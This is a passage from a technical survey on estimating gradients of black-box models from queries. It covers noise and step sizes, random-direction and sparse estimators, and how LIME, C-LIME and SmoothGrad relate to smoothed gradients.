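and 1 is the vector of m ones. The term uuᵀ comes from the error in the centre output and vanishes when the offsets sum to zero. For forward differences, each entry has variance 2ν²/Δ², and any two entries have a correlation of ½. The shared error shifts all the entries by the same amount, so it does not affect comparisons between inputs. For central differences, each entry has variance ν²/(2Δ²) and the entries are uncorrelated.

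If m offsets of length Δ sum to zero and cover all directions evenly, the root-mean-square length of the noise error is

nν / (√m·Δ)

With n = 10, ν = 0.0001 and Δ = 0.01, the noise error is 0.022 for twenty such offsets and 0.0022 for 2,000. Averaging does not reduce the truncation error, so a user with more queries should also reduce the radius. The total error then falls more slowly than the noise error would at a fixed radius. Halving the total error takes about 16 times as many queries with forward differences and 8 times as many with central differences. Estimators that use random directions also have a sampling error, which the next section covers.

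Another way to use extra queries is to combine several step sizes. *A Mixed Finite Differences Scheme for Gradient Approximation* (Boresta, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) takes a weighted average of central differences at steps t, 2t, 3t and so on, and proves that this average has strictly lower noise variance than a single central difference at step t. The comparison favors the average because it uses several times as many queries and includes longer steps, where central differences are less noisy anyway.

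Ordinary least squares, fitted to pairs at several distances along an axis, produces a similar average, with each central difference weighted by the square of its step. Boresta and colleagues' weights multiply that square by a Gaussian factor, which reduces the influence of the longest steps. For steps of Δ/2 and Δ, the least-squares weights are 1/5 and 4/5, and the variance is 20% lower than for the pair at Δ alone. Querying the pair at Δ twice would cut the variance by 50%. Mixing step sizes is therefore more useful when repeated queries return identical errors, or when the user is unsure which radius is right.

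### Outputs that the interface rounds

The credit model shows what rounding does. If its interface rounds the repayment probability to two decimals, ε is 0.005. With debt fixed at 5, the second derivative of the probability with respect to income never exceeds 0.00047, so the best forward step is 2√(0.005/0.00047), or about 6.5 thousand euros. The true slope for the applicant who earns 30 is 1.68 percentage points per thousand:

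| Step (thousand euros) | Rounded outputs | Estimated slope | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 and 0.42 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| 6.5 | 0.40 and 0.51 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.40 and 0.85 | 1.50 | 0.74 |

At the smallest step, income appears to have no effect. The error in the estimate at 6.5 is smaller than its bound because the rounding errors happen to offset the error from curvature.

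Converting rounded probabilities to log-odds multiplies the rounding error by about 1/(p(1 − p)). An error of 0.005 becomes 0.02 at p = 0.5 but 0.5 at p = 0.99.

### Arithmetic noise in language models

Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which store few digits. Computers also round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on its order. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that outputs vary because servers group requests from different users into batches, and the processor changes the order of its sums with the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the arithmetic can be perfectly repeatable for a fixed batch, so the variation users see often comes from changes in the batch. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns users that identical requests may return slightly different outputs over time.

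Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this effect in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and recorded how much the gap between the two highest logits changed at 32,640 positions. That gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. The last two columns below apply the forward-difference formulas to a hypothetical output with noise of this size, ten inputs and L = 4. In these columns, ε is half the 99.9th percentile of the measured changes, because each change is a difference between two outputs.

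| Number format | Typical change | 99.9th percentile | Best Δ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (fp32) | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 16-bit (fp16) | 0.0105 | 0.047 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| 16-bit (bf16) | 0.084 | 0.375 | 0.43 | 5.5 |

In bf16, a gradient can be distinguished from zero using this bound only if its length exceeds 5.5. The figures include only the effect of batching, and rounding that is the same in both runs adds further error.

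About half the changes in the 16-bit formats were exactly zero. In one test, the instruction-tuned version of the model showed no changes for texts of 512 tokens, but changes at more than half the positions for texts of 256 tokens. A few identical answers are therefore weak evidence that an output is free of noise.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts 50 times in varying batches, using four models on four types of processor. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied appreciably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range, so the difference comes from the softmax function. Switching from probabilities to log-odds helps little with this kind of noise, because the factor p(1 − p) scales both the gradient and the noise.

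Besides batching, outputs can vary because many servers store intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 multi-step tasks, sending requests one at a time. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and log-probability. Reuse changed Qwen2.5-7B's output in 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with four-bit weights. Queries around one centre point often share most of their text, so they are likely to trigger reuse. If only the first query, at the centre, runs without stored results, its error enters every difference. Offsets that sum to zero remove that error, and someone who runs the model locally can switch reuse off.

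Some interfaces return only generated text or a decision. The user then has to estimate a probability p from the share of k sampled answers, which has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). At p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.05 with 100 answers, and reducing it to 0.0001 would take 25 million. Models that contain an inner optimisation or root search have another source of noise. Kostyrka warns that small input changes can make the routine stop at a different step, which makes the output jump.

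### Estimating the noise level

The simplest way to estimate ν is to repeat the query at the centre point and calculate the standard deviation of the outputs. According to Fu and colleagues, the relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(2(N − 1)) for N runs, or 10% for 50 runs. Ten runs give an error of 24%, which is small enough for choosing a radius.

Repeating a query cannot detect an error that is the same each time. In the credit example, the interface would return 0.40 every time, which suggests no noise. *Estimating Computational Noise on Parametric Curves* (2024) describes ECNoise, a program that can detect such errors with a difference table. It queries the model at equally spaced points along a line and takes differences repeatedly. If the points are close enough, the differences of a smooth function almost vanish after a few rounds, while those of independent errors grow at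 a known rate. The variance of the errors is 2 times its original value in the first differences, 6 times in the second and 20 times in the third.

For incomes from 30 to 35 thousand euros, the table is:

| | Values | Estimated ν |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded outputs | 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49 | |
| First differences | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Second differences | 0, −0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.0029 |
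| Third differences | −0.01, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.0032 |

Each estimate is the square root of the mean squared difference divided by 2, 6 or 20. The first row of differences still contains the slope, so its estimate is too large. The next two estimates roughly agree. For comparison, errors spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005 have a standard deviation of 0.0029. If the points had been only 0.1 thousand euros apart, the model could have returned 0.40 at all of them, and every difference in the table would have been zero.

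*Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions via Quasi-Newton Methods* (2018) reports that ECNoise normally uses 4 to 8 queries for random noise and 6 to 10 for deterministic noise, and that 4 and 6, respectively, were enough in the paper's implementation.

The radius formulas need a bound ε on the error, not its standard deviation ν. For uniformly distributed errors, ε is √3·ν, which gives 0.005 here. Gaussian errors have no strict bound, and Marchetti and Bonvin use 3ν for ε in one of their tests.

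### Estimating the curvature

A second difference along a line gives a rough value for L:

(f(x + t) − 2f(x) + f(x − t)) / t²

Noise can change the second-difference estimate of L by up to 4ε/t², so t must be much larger than the step used to estimate a gradient. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) estimates L with second differences and chooses t using an iterative search by Moré and Wild. In the credit example with rounded outputs, t = 1 could give an error of 0.02, about 40 times the largest possible curvature. With t = 20, the outputs are 0.14, 0.40 and 0.73, and the estimate is (0.14 − 2 × 0.40 + 0.73)/20² = 0.07/400 = 0.000175.

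That is well below the limit of 0.00047, partly because a second difference averages the curvature over its interval, while L has to bound the largest curvature. Using it increases the step from 6.5 to 10.7, but this raises the error bound by only about an eighth. *Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions via Quasi-Newton Methods* also finds the step formulas fairly insensitive to such estimates, and for central differences it uses the second-derivative estimate in place of a third-derivative estimate.

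With several inputs, L must hold in every direction, so it is safer to measure the second difference along several lines and use the largest absolute value. This estimate is good enough to set a radius, but it does not guarantee the error bound, because the model may curve more sharply somewhere the user did not sample.

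## Models with many inputs and few queries

The error bounds so far require at least as many samples as inputs, so a model with many inputs needs many queries. The image classifier Inception-v3 takes 268,203 numbers as input, so forward differences around a single image would take 268,204 queries, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) point out in *Prior Convictions*.

### What the fit returns when m is below n

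With fewer samples than inputs, the shortest gradient that fits the outputs can be far from the true one. Suppose the log-odds in the credit example were exactly linear with gradient (0.07, −0.18), and a user queried only one point besides the centre, at the offset (1, 1). The output would change by −0.11, so any gradient (a, b) with a + b = −0.11 would fit. The shortest is (−0.055, −0.055), which has the wrong sign for income.

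The true gradient is the sum of (−0.055, −0.055), which lies along the offset, and (0.125, −0.125), which is perpendicular to it. The query gives no information about the perpendicular part, and the fit sets it to zero. The same happens with any number of samples below n. For a locally linear model d = S∇f, so the estimate is S⁺S∇f, and S⁺S is now the projection onto the directions that the offsets span instead of the identity. With the Taylor remainders r and the noise e included, the error is

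g − ∇f = −(I − S⁺S)∇f + S⁺r + S⁺e

Neither a smaller radius nor less noise reduces the first term.

If the m directions are random, the fit keeps on average m/n of the gradient's squared length, where n is the number of inputs. This is because projecting a fixed gradient onto m random directions keeps the same share, on average, as projecting a randomly rotated gradient onto m fixed axes, and each of the rotated gradient's n entries accounts for an average of 1/n of its squared length. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is the square root of the share kept.

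A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With 78 random offsets, the fit keeps about a tenth of the gradient's squared length, and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.32, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 across draws. The error is 95% as long as the gradient, and reducing it to half the gradient's length would take 588 offsets. For a single random direction, *Beyond Backpropagation* calculates an average cosine of √(2/(πn)), which is 0.03 for 784 inputs.

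A cosine of 0.32 is too low to interpret individual pixels. If all 784 entries of the true gradient had the same magnitude, each entry of the estimate would have the right sign only about 63% of the time. A pixel with ten times the typical sensitivity would still stand out from the noise by more than three standard deviations.

The projection also shrinks the gradient. In their 2026 review, Berahas and colleagues describe a rescaled version that is correct on average over the random directions. With 78 offsets, rescaling multiplies the estimate by about ten. This leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged but raises the typical relative error from 0.95 to 3.0. The review also covers stepping along a random subset of the input axes. On average, this method keeps the same share of the gradient's squared length as the projection, but it gives 78 accurate entries and leaves the other 706 unknown,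 so it is better for someone interested in particular inputs.

### Averaging along random directions

A popular alternative avoids solving equations altogether. It draws m random vectors uᵢ with independent standard Gaussian entries, queries the model at the offsets τuᵢ and averages:

g = (1/m) · Σ [(f(x + τuᵢ) − f(x)) / τ] · uᵢ

Each term is a finite difference along uᵢ multiplied by uᵢ. For a linear model, the term equals (∇f·uᵢ)uᵢ, and its expected value is ∇f because the entries of uᵢ are independent with variance 1. For a curved model, the expected value is the smoothed gradient, which is the average of the model's gradient over the Gaussian distribution around the centre point. Subtracting f(x) doesn't change the expected value, but it keeps the variance from growing without limit as τ shrinks.

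*ZOIF* (2026) uses this estimator to measure how training examples influence a language model. It estimates the gradient with respect to the model's parameters instead of its inputs and needs only m + 1 forward passes.

In matrix form, least squares with m ≥ n computes (SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀd, while averaging computes Sᵀd/(mτ²). Averaging replaces SᵀS with its expected value, mτ²I, which may be quite different from the actual matrix. For the two nearly parallel credit queries, (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), least squares recovers the gradient (0.07, −0.18) exactly, but averaging with τ = 1 gives about (−0.099, −0.100), again with the wrong sign for income. But averaging is much less sensitive to noise, because it never divides by a small singular value. The earlier error of 0.01 in the second output, which moved the least-squares estimate by 0.07, moves the averaged estimate by only 0.007.

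The averaging error remains even when the outputs are exact and the radius is tiny. For a linear model, Berahas and colleagues calculate that the expected squared relative error is (n + 1)/m. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula, in which using random entries of +1 and −1 reduces n + 1 to n − 1. This choice of distribution makes little difference when there are hundreds of inputs.

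The table compares the two methods on a linear model with 784 inputs and exact outputs. The figures are typical values for random Gaussian directions.

| Samples m | Least squares: cosine | Least squares: relative error | Averaging: cosine | Averaging: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| 78 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| 392 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| 784 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
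| 3,136 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

When the number of samples m is much smaller than the number of inputs n, the least-squares and averaging estimates point in almost the same direction and differ mainly in length. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so SSᵀ is close to nτ²I and the least-squares estimate is about m/n times the average. As m approaches n, the directions overlap more, and only least squares corrects for the overlap.

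Ilyas and colleagues prove a theorem about this agreement. With probability at least 1 − p,

⟨g_LS, ∇f⟩ − ⟨g_avg, ∇f⟩ ≤ O(√((m/n)·log³(m/p)))·‖∇f‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, g_LS is the shortest least-squares solution and g_avg is the averaging estimate. They conclude that the two are essentially equivalent when m is far below n. In this simplified form the limit is loose, because ⟨g_LS, ∇f⟩ is itself only about (m/n)‖∇f‖², which is smaller than √(m/n)‖∇f‖². Ilyas and colleagues rely on a more precise version for a meaningful limit. The cosines in the table support the same conclusion for linear models.

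With n perpendicular unit directions, the averaging formula, suitably rescaled, is identical to the linear fit, as *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues, 2019) shows. Making the directions perpendicular takes some extra arithmetic but no extra queries.

### How many random directions are enough

In their 2021 comparison, Berahas and colleagues ask how many directions guarantee a relative error of at most θ with a failure probability of at most δ. Their simplified condition for Gaussian smoothing is

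m ≥ 36n/(δθ²) + (3n + 24)/(16δ)

For n = 100, θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound for Gaussian smoothing comes to about 144,000 directions. Forward differences need 100, and their guarantee has no failure probability. Both guarantees require the gradient to be long enough relative to the noise, and in this example the minimum length is 30 times greater for Gaussian smoothing than for forward differences.

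The figure of 144,000 is a loose upper bound on the number needed. A sharper condition in the same paper gives about 44,600. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the estimate, so the requirement grows in proportion to 1/δ. For directions drawn uniformly from a sphere, a stronger inequality applies, and the requirement grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The simplified condition then gives about 70,000 and the sharper one about 22,800.

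Berahas and colleagues also prove that Gaussian smoothing needs at least 149 directions for a linear function, though they call this lower bound weak. The mean and variance of the squared error for a linear function suggest that it needs about 500. That would be five times as many directions as forward differences need, instead of 1,440 times as many.

Their simulations point to a similar ratio. For a linear function of 32 inputs, they repeated the estimate 10,000 times. With one direction, the relative error was never below 1. With 128 directions, or four per input, it was below 0.5 about half the time. They then tested the estimate at 5,330 points on 69 standard test functions, most of them curved. The table gives the share of estimates with a relative error below 0.5.

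| Method | Directions | No noise, radius 10⁻⁵ | Noise 10⁻⁴, radius 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward differences | n | 95% | 59% |
| Linear fit, random directions | n | 91% | 38% |
| Gaussian smoothing | n | 6% | 5% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 4n | 50% | 33% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 8n | 84% | 63% |
| Sphere smoothing | 4n | 67% | 46% |
| Sphere smoothing | 8n | 94% | 71% |

Without noise, both smoothing methods do worse than forward differences, even with eight times as many directions. With noise, both do better than forward differences at 8n directions, but a fair comparison would use the same number of queries for forward differences. Central differences need only 2n queries, and at a radius of 10⁻² they met the target at 91% of the noisy points. The linear fit with n random directions does worse than forward differences because a square random design matrix tends to have a small σ_min.

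Forward or central differences are therefore the better choice for a user who can make n queries. With fewer than n queries, least squares and averaging find nearly the same direction, and the practical way to improve on both is to use knowledge about the model.

### Grouping inputs into regions

Ilyas and colleagues point out that least squares is optimal only if nothing is known about the gradient in advance. In images, however, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so a user can divide the image into regions and change all the pixels in a region together.

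A 28 × 28 image divides into 49 tiles of 4 × 4 pixels. Raising every pixel of one tile by t changes the output by about t times the sum of the tile's 16 gradient entries, so dividing the change by 16t gives an estimate of their average. Covering the whole image takes 50 queries, one for the original image and one for each tile.

The accuracy depends on how the entries vary within a tile:

- If they are all equal, the result is the exact gradient.
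- If they are unrelated to one another, the averages keep 49/784 of the squared length, or about 6%, the same as 49 random offsets would.
- If neighbouring entries have opposite signs, they cancel. A model that detects edges by subtracting each pixel from the next could appear completely insensitive.

Grouping is no worse on average than random sampling unless neighbouring entries tend to cancel each other out. The boundaries of the groups also matter. *On Gradient-Like Explanation under a Black-Box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) warns that dividing an image along its visible edges, as LIME commonly does, can split features that the classifier relies on.

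### Restricting the offsets to a subspace

Using regions is one way to confine the offsets to a subspace, a smaller set of directions. If the q columns of a matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the user queries f(x + Pv) for small vectors v and fits a gradient with only q entries. This fit estimates Pᵀ∇f and doesn't recover the part of ∇f outside the subspace.

The earlier limit still applies when the subspace is chosen at random, because even a perfect fit within the subspace keeps only q/n of the gradient's squared length on average. The general bound on the number of queries in *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024) is consistent with this, since it still grows in proportion to n. The paper improves on that bound only under additional assumptions about the function near the solution.

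A subspace helps when there is reason to expect the gradient to lie mostly inside it. *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (Jiang, Adigun and colleagues, 2020) estimates the gradient of an evaluation metric that can only be queried, for a model with many parameters. The paper assumes that the metric depends mainly on a few known loss functions, such as the average losses on positive and negative examples. Its method perturbs the model, records how the metric and these losses change, and fits the metric's gradient with respect to the losses. The part of the metric that the losses cannot explain limits the accuracy of the estimate.

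A softer approach is to favour some directions when sampling. *Position* (2026) describes the choice of random directions as central to controlling the variance of such estimates. Hübotter and colleagues choose directions for perturbing a network's weights according to which patterns are strong in each layer's inputs. A setting, κ, controls how strongly the sampling favours these patterns. At κ = 0, all directions are equally likely and the only bias comes from curvature. Larger values reduce the variance but add bias. Agreement with the true gradient improved steadily up to κ = 1 and levelled off by about κ = 2.

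Their method needs the network's internal activations, which a user with only query access cannot see. Such a user could instead favour the directions in which the input data vary most. This assumes that the model responds mainly to changes in those directions, but a model can also be very sensitive to changes that never occur in its data.

### Sparse regression when few inputs matter

If only a few inputs influence the output, the user doesn't have to know in advance which ones they are. Suppose that the model is linear and exactly one of its 1,024 inputs matters. The first offset raises every input by t, so the output changes by t times the unknown slope. Each of the next ten offsets raises half the inputs and lowers the rest, according to one binary digit of each input's number. If the output changes in the same direction as it did the first time, the input that matters was raised; if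 not, it was lowered. Each of these ten offsets thus gives one digit of that input's number, so eleven offsets are enough to identify the input and its slope.

The shortest least-squares solution for the same eleven offsets would make this answer hard to see, because it gives the relevant input 11/1,024 of its true slope and several irrelevant inputs 9/1,024 of that slope. Sparse regression instead chooses the gradient with the smallest sum of absolute entries among those that fit, which here is exactly the true gradient.

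For gradients with about s important entries, Qiu and Tong (*Gradient Compressed Sensing*, 2024) reduce the queries needed per gradient estimate from the order of s·log(n/s) to the order of s·log log(n/s). They report that their method significantly outperformed 12 other methods on functions with 10,000 inputs.

Curvature causes more error in this approach than it would with a step of t along one axis, because an offset that moves all 1,024 inputs by t has length 32t. The approach also requires the gradient to be sparse. Ilyas and colleagues found no such structure in the loss gradients of image classifiers, so sparsity is more plausible for a table with many irrelevant columns than for a photograph.

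### GEEX: explaining image classifiers by queries alone

Cai and Wunder's GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation) combines random directions with soft grouping. It estimates the average gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input image, then multiplies each pixel's entry by that pixel's difference from the baseline. This approximates integrated gradients, an established method that needs access to the model's internal gradients. The result describes each pixel's contribution relative to the baseline rather than the local gradient.

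GEEX makes 5,000 queries per image, each at a random point on the path plus Gaussian noise. For ImageNet photographs, Cai and Wunder also blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together. They acknowledge that blurring departs from the independent sampling that gradient estimation assumes, so they recommend it only for images with many pixels.

Each ranking's score in the table is the average proportional fall in the model's confidence when pixels are deleted in order of importance, so higher scores are better. Deleting a pixel means replacing it with its baseline value.

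| Method | Access | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Internal | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | Internal | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 |
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| RISE (random masks) | Queries | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| Plain gradient estimate | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
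| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

GEEX beat the other query-based methods on all three datasets. It slightly outperformed integrated gradients on the 28 × 28 images but fell behind on the 299 × 299 ImageNet images. The number of inputs explains much of this gap. GEEX draws its noise in opposite pairs, so 5,000 queries provide 2,500 directions. For a linear model, averaging over that many directions gives an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.87 with 784 inputs, but below 0.2 with 89,401. Cai and Wunder found that GEEX approached integrated gradients on ImageNet as they increased the number of queries.

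On ImageNet, the plain gradient estimate did slightly worse than deleting pixels at random. Estimation error cannot be the whole reason, because SmoothGrad uses exact gradients from inside the model and scored just as badly. Cai and Wunder attribute both results to saturation, the flattening of the output around confident predictions. But when they replaced deleted pixels with Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad scored 0.856 and the plain estimate 0.729, compared with 0.743 for random order, so estimation error probably contributed as well in that test.

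### ZOO-Prune: measuring sensitivity without its direction

Some uses need only the gradient's length, which measures how strongly the model responds overall and takes far fewer queries to estimate than the gradient's direction. For a model with n inputs, the squared slope along a random unit direction is ‖∇f‖²/n on average, so averaging the squared slopes over 64 directions and multiplying by n estimates the squared length. The square root of this estimate gives the length with a typical error of about 9%, however many inputs the model has.

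*ZOO-Prune* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure to speed up vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models convert an image into hundreds or thousands of vectors, called visual tokens, many of which are redundant. ZOO-Prune moves each token by 0.01 both ways along 64 random directions and records the average size of the response. It then keeps tokens that produce a strong response and differ from those already chosen.

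Testing every token through the full vision encoder would be far too slow, so Kim and colleagues measure the response of the small projection layer that passes visual tokens to the language model. Their method therefore needs access to that layer. The projection layer is only a rough substitute for the encoder, as its rankings had correlations of 0.55 and 0.49 with the encoder's on two benchmarks.

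With only the 160 selected tokens out of 2,880, LLaVA-NeXT-7B nevertheless kept 95.4% of its average score across nine benchmarks and ran up to 2.3 times faster. Selecting by sensitivity alone kept 91.2%, and selecting for variety alone kept 92.4%, so sensitivity was useful mainly in combination with variety. Kim and colleagues varied the number of directions on one benchmark, and accuracy stayed stable from 16 to 160.

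## What LIME and SmoothGrad estimate

LIME explains a prediction using only queries to the model, while SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients, but a simplified version of LIME estimates the same quantity as SmoothGrad, a smoothed gradient. Standard LIME estimates a different quantity, and with some settings the coefficients it returns are close to zero.

### LIME as weighted, penalised least squares

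*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to explain any classifier by approximating it near one input with an interpretable model, usually a linear one. The procedure perturbs the input, queries the model at each perturbed copy xᵢ, and chooses an intercept c and coefficients v that minimize

Σ πᵢ(f(xᵢ) − c − v·zᵢ)² + λ‖v‖²

The vector zᵢ describes the copy in terms of simplified features, and the weight πᵢ falls with distance from the original. The last term is a ridge penalty of strength λ, which favours small coefficients. If zᵢ were simply the offset and λ were zero, this would be the weighted least-squares fit with a free intercept. Standard LIME departs from gradient estimation in four ways:

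- Its features are on or off. For a photograph, LIME divides the image into regions and either keeps each region or replaces it with a reference, such as its average colour. For a table, it divides each input's range into bins and records only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the original.
- Its neighbourhood is wide. A typical image sample has half its regions switched off. On ImageNet photographs, Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured a typical distance from the original of about 0.7 times the length of the image vector itself.
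- It adds the ridge penalty, with λ = 1 by default.
- It often keeps only a few features. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, give six as the default limit.

An on/off coefficient is closer to a finite difference over a long step than to a slope. Switching off a region moves its pixels all the way to the reference, and LIME doesn't divide the change in output by that distance. The coefficient therefore depends on the reference. Tan and colleagues compared explanations based on six references, including black, white and the region's average colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average overlap between the top-ranked regions stayed below 0.7, where 1 means the same region always came first.

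Keeping only a few features can also change their coefficients. In the credit example with offsets (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), fitting debt alone gives a slope of about −0.11 instead of −0.18, because the debt coefficient then includes part of the effect of income. This does not happen when there are enough samples and they vary the features independently. Even then, a feature left out of a list of six may have a nonzero slope.

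### From LIME's fit to the smoothed gradient

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) introduces C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes all four departures. C-LIME draws samples *a* from a Gaussian distribution centred at x with covariance matrix Σ, weights them equally, and fits a linear function of the original inputs without a penalty. The usual choice is Σ = τ²I, which varies each input independently with standard deviation τ.

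With unlimited samples, the fit minimizes the expected squared error

E[(f(a) − c − g·(a − x))²]

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = E[f(a)], since a − x averages zero. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

E[(a − x)(a − x)ᵀ] g = E[(a − x)f(a)]

The matrix on the left is Σ by definition. The right-hand side is cov(a, f(a)), the vector of covariances between each input and the output. Hence

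g = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a))

Stein's lemma connects this covariance to the gradient. With one input, the Gaussian density φ satisfies φ′(t) = −(t − x)φ(t)/τ². Substituting this and integrating by parts gives

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫(t − x)f(t)φ(t)dt = −τ²∫f(t)φ′(t)dt = τ²∫f′(t)φ(t)dt

Dividing by τ² leaves E[f′(a)], the average slope over the samples. With several inputs, the lemma reads cov(a, f(a)) = ΣE[∇f(a)], so

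g = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)) = E[∇f(a)]

This is the smoothed gradient, which is also the expected value of the averaging estimator for random Gaussian directions. SmoothGrad estimates it by using the model's internals to compute gradients at noisy copies of the input and then averaging them, while C-LIME needs only the model's outputs.

The result holds for any invertible Σ. Correlation between the sampled inputs only changes where the gradient is averaged. It doesn't mix up the inputs' effects, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for it.

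The equality fails for functions with jumps. Agarwal and colleagues state the lemma for functions whose derivatives exist almost everywhere and have finite averages, but integration by parts also requires the function to be continuous. Take a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the centre point. Its slope is zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad returns 0. With τ = 1, C-LIME returns 0.40, because larger inputs go with larger outputs. The two methods can therefore disagree on models with jumps, such as decision trees.

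### How far the smoothed gradient is from the gradient at the point

For a quadratic function the two are equal, because changes in slope on opposite sides of the centre cancel. Other functions can behave differently:

| Function and centre point | Spread τ | Gradient at the point | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ at 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| x³ at 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| max(0, x) at −0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0000003 |
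| max(0, x) at −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

The slope of x³ is 3x², which is 0 at zero but averages 3τ² around it. The function max(0, x) has slope 0 below zero and 1 above it, so its smoothed gradient is the probability that a sample lands above zero. Only a smaller τ, not more samples, reduces the difference between the smoothed gradient and the local one.

If the gradient is L-Lipschitz, the smoothed gradient differs from the gradient at the centre by at most √n·Lτ, since a typical offset has length √n·τ. If the Hessian is M-Lipschitz, the linear changes in the gradient cancel on averaging, and the difference is at most nMτ²/2. For x³, which has M = 6, the difference equals this second bound.

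With many inputs, even a small τ produces long offsets. *SmoothGrad* (2017) recommends noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. For the 268,203 inputs of Inception-v3, scaled to run from 0 to 1, 10% noise gives offsets about 52 units long, while changing one input from its minimum to its maximum moves the image by 1 unit. The recommendation is based on inspecting heatmaps, in which this range seemed to balance sharpness against structure. The paper also reports that the ideal level depends on the image, and that averaging more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

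Such wide averaging is popular because image gradients can be erratic. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to smooth its heatmaps, explains that a small perturbation can change the gradient sharply even when the image looks the same and the model's classification doesn't change. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether these fluctuations reflect real features of the model. If they do, smoothing hides part of the model's behaviour.

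The derivation above shows that, for plain gradients of a continuous model and Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad smooths the gradient of the prediction function in expectation, though a finite average can still be rough. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports an objection by Seo and colleagues that SmoothGrad does not smooth this gradient at all. The objection may be stronger when SmoothGrad averages some other kind of heatmap.

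Smoothing also makes explanations more stable from one input to the next. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the smoothed gradient is Lipschitz when the gradient's length never exceeds G, and they give the constant as G/(2τ). This constant is too small by a factor of up to two, because the proof equates the integral of the absolute difference between two densities with their total variation distance, which is half that integral. For f(x) = |x|, where G = 1, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of 0.80/τ at zero, which is above the claimed limit of 0.50/τ. The corrected proof gives G/τ. With either constant, doubling τ halves the limit on how much nearby explanations can differ, whatever the number of inputs.

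### How many samples C-LIME needs

Agarwal and colleagues also bound the number of samples that brings each method within a distance α of its expected value, with a failure probability of at most δ. For SmoothGrad, it is enough that

m ≥ C(G/α)² ln(n/δ)

where C is an unspecified constant. For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, the condition is

m ≥ Cn ln(n/δ) / min(ατ², ατ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/τ²)²

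With 15 inputs, ‖x‖ = 1, α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and τ = 1, the C-LIME condition gives about 8,600C samples. Reducing τ to 0.1 multiplies this by a million. The dependence on ‖x‖ comes from measuring inputs from the origin in the proof. Moving the origin does not affect a fit with a free intercept, so someone who measures offsets from the centre point can ignore this dependence.

Their experiments needed far fewer samples. They trained small neural networks, with two layers of 10 units, on three tasks: classifying simulated data with two inputs, predicting bankruptcy among Polish companies from 15 inputs, and predicting online purchases from 11. With τ = 1 on standardised inputs, the average gap between SmoothGrad and C-LIME had closed on all three tasks after about 100 samples. SmoothGrad converged faster than C-LIME and gave more similar explanations for neighbouring inputs. On the bankruptcy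 data, a network with 86% accuracy needed more samples than one with 96%.

A hundred samples is almost seven per input for the bankruptcy model but far less than one per pixel for an MNIST digit, so the figure does not apply to images.

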